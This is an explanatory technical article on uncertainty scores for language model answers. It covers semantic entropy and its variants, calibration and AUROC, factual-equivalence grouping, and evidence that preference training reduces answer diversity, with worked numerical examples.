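# Uncertainty scores for language model answers and their agreement with human judgement

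## What an uncertainty score measures

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. An uncertainty score is a number given to an answer or a set of answers, and the higher it is, the less a reader should trust them. With a confidence score, a higher number means more trust. A clinic might use an uncertainty score to send doubtful answers to a doctor, and a program that has generated five answers might use it to choose which one to show.

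Researchers compute uncertainty scores from the model's internal probabilities, from how much several answers agree, from checks on individual claims, or from other models trained on human preferences. These scores often share names but don't all measure the same thing, so it helps to establish what each one measures before comparing it with human judgement.

### How a model draws an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the loop, the program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a stop token or the answer reaches its maximum length.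 The probability of a token with raw score z is

p = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z′ / T)

where the sum runs over the raw scores z′ of all tokens, and T, the *temperature*, is a setting that a user or developer chooses. Suppose that only three tokens are in play after the words "The capital of Australia is". The temperature then moves their probabilities as follows.

| Token | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
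|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Canberra | 1.3 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Melbourne | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank. At a temperature near zero, the program picks Sydney every time. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) classes it as deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same output.

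At temperatures above zero, the model picks each token partly by chance. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* that the rest of a language model is deterministic, so repeated answers vary only because of this random choice. Each choice also affects later ones, because the model computes every later probability from the text so far. For example, an answer that opens with "Many people think" will continue differently from one that opens with "Canberra".

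Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer, so three tokens at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 make 0.43. That product is already a confidence score, but it shrinks as answers get longer and splits the probability of one meaning among all the ways of wording it. Many commercial models also do not expose the token probabilities. Sampling several answers and comparing them requires only the text. Moore and colleagues note that with enough samples from the same prompt, the frequency of each answer converges on the probability that the model gives it.

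In an invented example, a program asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and gets ten answers, each worded differently. Six name Sydney ("It's Sydney", "The capital is Sydney" and so on), three name Canberra, which is correct, and one names Melbourne. A model with the probabilities in the T = 1 column would produce this split more often than any other, but still in only about 11% of batches of ten, so a score from ten draws is a noisy estimate.

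A score that compares sampled answers also depends on the temperature. At temperature zero the samples are all identical, so ten answers of "Sydney" would look like perfect certainty. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) lists this among the limits of its own methods. It adds that such scores may miss errors the model has learned from its training text, a limit that holds at any temperature. A token probability is the chance that the model writes a word, not the chance that the resulting sentence is true.

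### One score per question, or one per answer

Lin and colleagues also drew a distinction that earlier work had often ignored. A question-level score, which they write U(x), depends only on the question x. It measures how widely the candidate answers spread, and all ten Australian answers share it. An answer-level score, C(x, s), depends on the question and on one particular answer s. If the score is simply the share of candidates that name the same city, each Sydney answer gets a confidence of 0.6, each Canberra answer 0.3 and the Melbourne answer 0.1. (Lin and colleagues reserve the word "uncertainty" for U and "confidence" for C. But the direction in which a number runs and the thing it describes are separate matters, and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 is a perfectly good answer-level uncertainty score for Sydney.)

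A question-level score and an answer-level score can disagree. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, that a model may show high uncertainty over its outputs in general but high confidence in a specific one. The reverse also happens, because programs usually draw answers at random and occasionally draw an unusual one. If nine of the ten answers had named Canberra and one Melbourne, the question-level score would have shown fairly low uncertainty, but the Melbourne answer would still have deserved no trust.

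Lin and colleagues report the highest accuracy that question-level and answer-level scores could reach. They drew 20 answers per question from several models, discarded the most uncertain answers first, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers over every possible amount of discarding. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, discarding at random gave 23.6%. A perfect question-level score would have reached 47.7%, and a perfect answer-level score 57.7%. The models are from 2023 and long out of date, but the gap doesn't depend on their age, because a question-level score has to keep or drop the right and wrong answers to a question together. Among real scores, the answer-level versions of two of their measures generally judged single answers better than question-level scores did.

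A question-level score is therefore suited to deciding whether to answer at all, but it can't be used to choose among candidate answers, because they all receive the same score.

### Open questions and missing knowledge

Ten answers can disagree because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the information. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the question or from noisy data, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) give the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which is ambiguous because it doesn't name a sport. Disagreement over a precise question about an obscure fact reflects missing knowledge. Nahum and colleagues stress that the remedies differ. Ambiguity calls for a clarifying question or no answer, while missing knowledge calls for a hedge, a search or a better model.

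Some questions look precise but are ambiguous. Lin and colleagues asked when the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl. As of 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were defensible answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. The question about Australia is unambiguous, so all of the spread over three cities comes from the model.

Counting disagreements does not separate these two sources, so the resulting score predicts errors less well on ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested how well six uncertainty scores predict errors in question answering. One of their examples is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", for which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" count as valid answers. The error rate rose with the uncertainty score when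 ambiguity was low, but was much the same at low and high scores when ambiguity was high. They also cite Tomov and colleagues (2025), who found that scores of this family performed almost at random on ambiguous question sets.

Ambiguous questions also appear in test sets that were not designed to include them. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia collection, are ambiguous. An uncertainty score may therefore perform poorly partly because the questions are ambiguous.

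Nahum and colleagues argue against using a model's answers to detect ambiguous questions. "What is the tallest building in the world?" can mean the highest tip or the highest occupied floor. If the same building is tallest by both measures, the answers agree and don't reveal the ambiguity. An unreliable model can also give different answers when a clear question is reworded, which makes the question look ambiguous. Their own method has a model write possible clarifications of the question and measures how many distinct readings there are, without answering any of them. The argument seems sound, but the method is still a weak detector and only slightly better than the answer-based ones. It scored 0.63 against their 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

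An uncertainty score should also ignore differences in wording that don't change the meaning. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model that has the right answer can word it in many equally correct ways. A score that compares strings of words will count these differences as uncertainty.

### Same meaning, true, or wanted

A *semantic score* measures whether the candidate answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, the best-known example, measures how the answers spread over groups that share a meaning. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, which makes it easy to apply. But it also means that if the question is the capital of Australia, ten answers naming Sydney would score as well as ten naming Canberra, the correct answer.

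A *factual score* measures whether the claims in an answer are true, usually by breaking the answer into claims and looking for support for each one in a source text or in further model output. An *alignment score* measures whether the answer follows the instructions, suits human preferences or respects stated values. If someone asks for the capital of Australia in one word, "Canberra" followed by four accurate paragraphs on the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne is true but a poor reply.

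The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) divides errors in a way that partly matches this. A factuality error contradicts real-world facts or invents something, while a faithfulness error departs from the user's instruction, the context the user supplied or the answer's own logic. An answer can contain either kind without the other. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) notes that researchers often reduce the uncertainty of an output to factual correctness, although it can also cover fit with the prompt, the task and the expected format.

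The three kinds of score come from largely separate lines of research. Semantic and factual scores belong mostly to work on uncertainty and on detecting false statements. Alignment scores belong to work on training and grading models by human preference, which uses reward models, which learn from human comparisons of answers, and model judges, which are language models prompted to grade answers. The overview of uncertainty methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues has 35 entries, none of them a reward model, which is indirect evidence of this separation. Some work draws on both the semantic and factual approaches. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) compares the same set of responses twice, once for similarity of meaning and once for the knowledge that a second model extracts from them.

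Inconsistent use of the word "semantic" makes these distinctions harder to follow. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic uncertainty" for the case where a prompt allows many valid continuations. A semantic score, however, rises with any disagreement in meaning, including disagreement caused by a lack of knowledge.

"Alignment" is a more confusing term, because it names two quite different measurements. The first is a text's agreement with a source, which the metric AlignScore measures. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it, a program splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the text under test into sentences. A trained model rates each sentence against each chunk, and the final score is the average of each sentence's best rating. AlignScore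 therefore checks facts, not what people want, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues use it to check a model's answers against reference answers.

The other measurement is whether a model is unsure about the same questions as people. Moore and colleagues call an uncertainty measure aligned if it corresponds to human uncertainty, and they chose opinion-survey questions with no right answer so that correctness would not interfere. If a question splits the public evenly, a model that is also split evenly between the options is well aligned in their sense. Alignment in this sense does not measure whether people would like the model's answer.

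### Calibration, AUROC and rank correlation

To test an uncertainty score, a researcher needs a judgement of whether each answer is correct, called the correctness label, and a method for comparing the scores with the labels. There are several such methods, and a score can do well on one and poorly on another.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. If a score gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8, then 80 of them should be right. Liu and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

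E[ f(s | x) | C(x, s) = c ] = c  for every c

where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In words, among the answers with confidence c, the share of right ones is c. The usual summary of how far a score falls short is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer.

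*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that separation as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The constant score ties every time and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The Australian case has seven wrong answers and three right ones, which makes 21 pairs. With one minus the vote share as the uncertainty score, Sydney gets 0.4, Canberra 0.7 and Melbourne 0.9. The wrong answer has the higher score only in the three pairs of Melbourne and Canberra, so the AUROC is 3/21, or 0.14, far worse than guessing. Researchers normally pool answers from many questions, so a single question with a wrong majority lowers the AUROC much less.

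AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it unchanged. Suppose that a score gives three right answers a confidence of 0.99 and two wrong answers a confidence of 0.95. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the average confidence is 0.97 while only 60% of the answers are right, and someone who trusted the answers scored 0.95 would be wrong both times. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because it ignores scale, since the confidence that a model states in words is often badly scaled and agreement among a few sampled answers can take only a few values.

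The same mismatch appears in real models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models whose scores separate right from wrong answers well but have high calibration error. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found a persistent trade-off between the two, with no method best at both. Poor calibration is the less serious fault, because a developer with some labelled answers can rescale a score that ranks well, but rescaling cannot make a constant score rank answers. Lin and colleagues rescaled their scores this way, and the new values tracked the probability of a correct answer.

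What counts as a good AUROC depends on the use. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, and withheld its least confident answers until only 5% of the remaining ones were wrong. This also withheld 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the right answers were still lost, and the loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher. Other distributions of confidence would give other figures, but the simulation suggests that a score with an AUROC of 0.8 can be much less useful in practice than one with an AUROC near 1.

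AUROC needs a verdict of right or wrong. Where people grade answers on a scale, or where a long answer is partly true, researchers often turn to *Spearman rank correlation*. They rank the answers by score, rank them again by human rating, and measure how far the two orders agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse. Without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

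where n is the number of answers and d the difference between an answer's two ranks. Say four answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and human ratings of 4, 5, 2 and 1. Only the top two have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. An uncertainty score for the same answers would give −0.8, and a reader has to check which direction a study uses before calling a negative figure bad.

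Values in practice tend to be lower than that. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) correlated confidence with graded factuality on biographies written by five models. An entailment-based score for individual claims had correlations of 0.44 to 0.66, depending on the model, while a version of semantic entropy applied to the whole response had correlations of 0.26 to 0.42.

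## Scoring agreement in meaning

Semantic entropy had the weaker correlations in that comparison, and biographies are a hard case for it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it for short answers that each make a single claim, so that differences in wording alone would not count as uncertainty.

### From ten answers to one number

A program samples several candidate answers, groups those that share a meaning, estimates the probability of each group and calculates the entropy of those probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across a set of options. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Its unit is the *nat* when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

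The program sorts answers by testing whether they mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues use entailment in both directions, so two answers are grouped together if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. "The capital is Sydney" and "Sydney is the capital" pass this test. "Sydney, a city of five million" and "Sydney" fail if it is applied strictly, because the longer answer guarantees the shorter one but not the reverse. The program tests each answer together with its question, because "Sydney" on its own isn't a statement and entails nothing.

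DeBERTa, a small language model trained on sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, classifies each pair of answers in both directions. To save time, the program compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group. It adds the answer to a group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so the program compares at most 45.

The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

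p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the groups c

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three separate answers. If the two Paris answers are grouped because they mean the same thing, their combined probability is 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.33.

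For models that don't expose their probabilities, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that only counts answers. If n_c of the N candidate answers fall into group c, then

SE(x) = −Σ (n_c / N) ln (n_c / N)

The ten answers about Australia give the following sum.

| City | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
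|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Canberra | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

All ten answers were worded differently, so a program that compared strings would count them as ten separate answers and calculate an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers. It would calculate the same entropy for ten differently worded answers that all meant Canberra, even though their semantic entropy is zero.

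An entropy of 0.90 is fairly high, since three equally common cities would give 1.10, and a sensible threshold might well flag the question. But the largest group, Sydney, is wrong, and a rule that returned an answer from the largest group would return it. The entropy would be the same if the counts for Sydney and Canberra were swapped.

In the version with probabilities, researchers often replace an answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because long answers have very small probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the geometric mean is 0.76, while the product is 0.43. Two such answers in one group would add up to 1.51, which can't be a probability, so Farquhar and colleagues divide each group's sum by the total over all groups.

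The 2023 and 2024 papers also estimate the entropy differently. The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues print takes the plain average of −ln p(c | x) over the groups found, so a rare group counts as much as a common one. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability. For two groups at 0.5 each, both methods give 0.69. For groups at 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted version gives 0.33 and the plain average gives 1.20, which would make the uneven split look more uncertain than the even one. The weighted version matches the definition better, and readers comparing published figures should check which version each study used.

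### The evidence for the method

Kuhn and colleagues ran their experiments on OPT, a family of models trained only to continue text, at sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which the model had to answer from memory, and CoQA, which supplies a paragraph to answer from. With ten answers per question, the largest model's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Using only the number of distinct meanings as the score gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model's answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right.

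They also checked the grouping by hand on 300 generated answers, and the entailment test matched their own labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. They labelled correctness more crudely, counting an answer as right if its overlap score with the reference answer, based on words shared in the same order, was above 0.3. By that rule, "The capital is Sydney" would be right if the reference were "The capital is Canberra". TriviaQA's references are mostly single words or very short phrases, which reduces this problem, and the results also held under exact matching.

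In their tests, raising the temperature made the answers more varied, which helps to expose disagreement, but also less accurate. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and report that their results did not depend much on such details.

Farquhar and colleagues also narrowed the claim to detecting *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw could have produced a different one. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, on one run and G12D on the next. Errors that a model makes consistently fall outside the definition, and semantic entropy can't detect them.

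Their main experiment tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and simple arithmetic. They withheld the source passages that some sets provide, because the models made too few errors with them. For each question they drew ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4 judged whether the extra answer was correct by comparing it with the reference. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, entropy over meanings had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The version that only counts the answers with each meaning did about as well as the one that uses their probabilities.

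Here the entailment test was a prompt to GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters. It still sometimes separated answers that agree for most purposes. For example, a model asked for the date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" other times. The program put these answers in separate groups and flagged the question as a likely confabulation.

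Scoring longer texts takes more steps. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, of which they judged 45 false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three more times. They calculated the semantic entropy of each question's three answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions to get the claim's score. This score predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

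For the biographies, they also loosened the grouping test, accepting a pair if one answer entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. The looser test allows differences in detail, but the result can depend on the order of the answers. For example, the answers might be "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates join its group and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it, the March date forms a second group and the entropy is 0.64.

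Later tests have been much less favourable. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) ran semantic entropy on three language models and three models that answer questions about images, each on three question sets. Over these 18 combinations, the mean AUROC was 0.610 with probabilities and 0.612 with counts alone. On TriviaQA it was 0.577, and for one model, Phi-3.5-mini, it was 0.458, worse than guessing.

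In the 2024 experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence and grouped the answers with GPT-3.5, whereas Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length and grouped them with a version of DeBERTa. The drop from 0.79 to 0.61 therefore can't be attributed to newer models alone. It is better evidence that the score is less reliable when answers vary in length and the grouping model is small.

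### Repairs to hard grouping

Semantic entropy gives one number per question and treats any two answers as either the same or different in meaning. Several later scores each relax one of these restrictions.

*Kernel language entropy*, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the groups with graded similarity. The entailment model doesn't only choose a label but also gives it a probability, and this probability becomes the strength of a link between two answers. The links form a matrix W. From it the program computes the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each answer's total link strength, and then the matrix K = exp(−tL). One can picture heat that starts at one answer and flows along the links for a time t. After rescaling K so that its eigenvalues λ sum to one, the score is

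KLE(x) = −Σ λ ln λ

For two answers with link strength w, the eigenvalues before rescaling are 1 and exp(−2tw). With t = 1, unrelated answers (w = 0) score 0.69, half-related ones (w = 0.5) score 0.58 and fully equivalent ones (w = 1) score 0.37. Hard grouping would give 0.69 or 0, with nothing in between for "1998" and "1 October 1998". (Full agreement doesn't reach zero here unless t is large, but for ranking questions only the order matters.)

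Hoche and colleagues tested two variants of kernel language entropy, which reached mean AUROCs of 0.677 and 0.682, compared with 0.610 for semantic entropy with the same entailment model. They used the settings that had worked best for kernel language entropy, so the comparison may slightly favour it. Still, the gap of about 0.07 suggests that semantic entropy's yes-or-no grouping of answers loses useful information.

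Long answers cause a different problem. Two paragraphs rarely entail each other in full, so nearly every answer ends up in its own group. The score is then near its maximum for most questions and can't separate them. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 50 questions from Qwen3-14B and grouped them by shared letter sequences. When answers could run to 40 tokens, they fell into 3.0 groups on average. At 200 tokens they fell into 8.3 groups, with a mean entropy of 1.93 out of a maximum of 2.30.

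*Nearest-neighbour entropy* avoids this by never forming groups. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built it on the similarity f between every pair of answers. With N answers and a scaling constant τ, it is

U(x) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp( f(sᵢ, sⱼ) / τ )

The exponential gives the most weight to each answer's closest neighbours, especially when τ is small. If no two of ten answers entail each other, semantic entropy is 2.30 whatever the answers contain. Nearest-neighbour entropy with τ = 1, by contrast, is −3.12 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8 because the answers share a core and differ in detail, and −2.62 if every pair has a similarity of only 0.2. The more scattered set correctly gets the higher score. A score of zero has no special meaning, and anyone who wanted to read the score as a probability would have to rescale it first.

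*Semantic density*, from Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), is an answer-level score. It measures how much probability lies near a given answer s in meaning:

SD(s) = Σ p(sᵢ | x) k(s, sᵢ) / Σ p(sᵢ | x)

The sums are over the sampled answers, and k measures how close two answers are in meaning, from 1 for the same meaning to 0 for a contradiction. An answer with a high density deserves more trust, so density is a confidence score.

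If all ten Australian answers are equally probable and k is 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise, each answer's density is its city's share of the votes, whereas semantic entropy gives a single score of 0.90 for the whole set. Density and vote share differ when answers partly agree. For example, an extra answer, "Sydney or Canberra", with a closeness of 0.5 to each of the nine answers naming one of those cities, would have a density of 0.45 but a vote share of zero among the ten. Sydney, the wrong answer, still scores highest on both measures.

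The program can also obtain candidate answers by *beam search* instead of random sampling. Random sampling often returns the same text several times, especially when answers are short, which wastes computing time. At each step of beam search, the program extends every partial answer by one token and keeps a fixed number of the most probable results. This produces a list of distinct answers and their probabilities.

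Duplicates can also distort the score. Semantic entropy, in the form Hoche and colleagues give, adds up the probabilities of all samples, so a text drawn six times is counted six times. For example, a model might answer in one word, with probabilities of 0.6 for "Sydney", 0.3 for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "Melbourne". If ten samples split six, three and one, the sums are 3.6, 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.59. A beam search that lists each word once gives the true entropy, 0.90. It would also list "Melbourne" every time, whereas ten random draws miss it 35% of the time.

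Beam search can miss disagreement when answers are longer, because the most probable texts may all be rewordings of one meaning. If a model has ten common ways of saying Sydney and each is more probable than any single way of saying Canberra, ten beams will contain no disagreement. The number of beams that share a meaning also doesn't indicate how probable that meaning is, because each distinct text appears only once, so the method requires access to the model's probabilities.

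### Same meaning or same answer

All these scores combine a test that compares answers in pairs with a rule that turns the comparisons into a number. Hoche and colleagues, writing in September 2026, argue that the main fault lies in the test, although researchers have kept refining the rule. "Charles Darwin" and "*The Origin of Species* was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" differ in meaning because the second adds a date, but both give the same answer to the question of who wrote the book. Hoche and colleagues call this *factual equivalence* and say that a test for grouping answers should measure it instead of sameness of meaning.

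Two answers are factually equivalent if they agree on the fact requested, even if both are wrong. For example, two answers that wrongly name Alfred Wallace are factually equivalent. A score built on this test is therefore still a semantic score.

To show the fault, the researchers compiled pairs of answers whose relation they knew and measured how similar several common tests rated them. The tests used an entailment model, an encoder that turns sentences into lists of numbers for comparison, and the internal states of the model that wrote the answers. There were 491 pairs with shared endings and 1,000 of every other kind. The last column of the table shows ratings from a replacement test they trained.

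| Existing test | Pairs | Same fact? | Existing test's rating | Trained test's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Internal states | A right and a wrong answer ending in the same four words | No | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Entailment model | The shortest and the longest correct answer | Yes | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Entailment model | A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | 0.27 | 0.57 |
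| Sentence encoder | A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The encoder's rating of 0.91 for conflicting answers is weak evidence against it by itself, because an encoder may rate all texts on one topic highly. Its rating of only 0.36 for pairs that did agree is stronger evidence. The entailment results come from deliberately extreme pairs, and the method would probably work better on two answers of similar length. The trained test ranks the pairs correctly, but its scores for a changed fact (0.45) and a bare reference (0.57) are uncomfortably close.

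To train the replacement, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 factual questions from Llama-3.1-8B, and another model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. They reasoned that two right answers to a question must agree on the fact, and that a right and a wrong answer must disagree. From each of the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one, they drew a right answer a, another right answer b and a wrong answer w. Training then adjusted a sentence encoder, which reads the question along with each answer, to reduce the loss

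max( 0, sim(a, w) − sim(a, b) + 0.2 )

The loss is zero once a is more similar to the other right answer than to the wrong one by at least 0.2. The wrong answer responds to the same question, so it usually shares the topic and much of the phrasing, and the encoder can separate it from the right answers only by the fact it states. With one of the scores, using wrong answers to the same question gave a mean AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.705 for answers to unrelated questions. Using only pairs of right answers gave 0.650, below the 0.679 of the untrained encoder.

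The procedure never uses two wrong answers as a matching pair, since they may be wrong in different ways. It therefore doesn't show whether the encoder groups together answers that repeat the same error. Hoche and colleagues report one example, in which two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France had a similarity of 0.980 and two naming Paris had 0.975. This is encouraging, but a single example is very weak evidence.

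They then put the trained encoder into existing scores without changing anything else. None of the models or question sets in this test were used in training. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 18 combinations.

| Score | Original test | Trained test |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, counts only | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy, with probabilities | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat version | 0.677 | 0.756 |
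| Kernel language entropy, Matérn version | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The new test improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons, which also cover a score computed from a single answer. Semantic entropy with the new test beats kernel language entropy with the old one, and the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 0.07 to 0.03 when both use the new test. This supports the claim that the old comparison test was limiting how well these scores performed. The new test is also faster, because it runs an encoder once per answer instead of running a model on every pair of answers. Comparing the 20 answers to a question took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds instead of more than a second.

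The gain varied widely. For semantic entropy, it was largest on TriviaQA, from 0.577 to 0.840, and small on a set of deliberately difficult questions about images, from 0.637 to 0.666. The gain also depends on how similar two answers must be to share a group. Hoche and colleagues fixed this threshold at 0.5 in advance. For count-only entropy, the AUROC ranged from 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.751 at 0.7.

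The new test needs examples of right and wrong answers for the task, even if a program supplies the labels, whereas the original scores needed none. The training and test questions also ask for short facts, so the results may not extend to advice or essays, where there may be no single fact on which two answers could agree. Because the baseline used DeBERTa, the experiment does not show how much the trained encoder would gain over a large model prompted to judge equivalence, which is closer to what Farquhar and colleagues did.

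### When the samples stop disagreeing

A better grouping test can't help if the candidate answers all actually agree. Chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches them to imitate example answers, and then preference training, which makes the answers people preferred more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method of preference training. In March 2026, Liu, an independent researcher, tested whether this training makes a model's samples converge, and calls the resulting damage to uncertainty scores the "alignment tax".

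Liu sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group. On a subset of 200 questions, the answers formed a single group for 28.5% of questions with the preference-trained Qwen3-14B and 1.0% with its base version, which was trained only to continue text. The average number of groups was 9.3 for the base version and 3.6 for the preference-trained one. Raising the temperature to 1.5 did not restore the variety. In a smaller test with 50 questions and five answers each, 38% of the questions still had a single group.

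These figures come from grouping answers by shared pairs of letters, and other tests give very different results. The 40% rises to 79% with a sentence encoder, but entailment models gave only 6% to 9% on the subset of 200. The range is wider still for Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 1.0% by shared letters to 78% or 92% with two different encoders, though the encoder figures rest on only 50 questions. Liu takes the high encoder figures as confirming that the letter-based measure understates the problem. The encoder ratings from Hoche and colleagues are a reason for caution, since an encoder that gives 0.91 to answers with opposite facts will merge answers that disagree. The two encoders also barely agreed on how many groups each question had (a correlation of 0.03). Liu counts this as a sign of robustness, but it more naturally suggests that at least one of them is unreliable here.

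The gap between the base and trained versions of Qwen3-14B is the best-supported part of the result, because it is large and the same grouping test was used throughout. Part of the gap may still reflect style, since base models tend to ramble and two rambling answers share few letter pairs even when they agree.

Liu compared three versions of Mistral-7B on the same 200 questions to find which training stage was responsible. The last column gives the average entropy of the next-token probabilities within a single answer.

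| Version | Questions with a single group | Mean number of groups | Token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 | 1.18 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 | 1.06 |
| After DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.78 |

Liu concludes that DPO drives the convergence, but the percentages behind this, 1.5% and 4.0% of 200 questions, amount to only three and eight questions. The mean number of groups fell by about as much during supervised fine-tuning as during DPO. In a second model family, Tulu 3, the share of questions with a single group rose only from zero to 0.5% after preference training, and the mean number of groups increased. Qwen3-14B showed the strongest effect, but no version from between the two stages is public. The data are consistent with the idea that preference training can cause convergence, to an extent that depends on the recipe, but they don't establish that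 DPO is the main cause in general.

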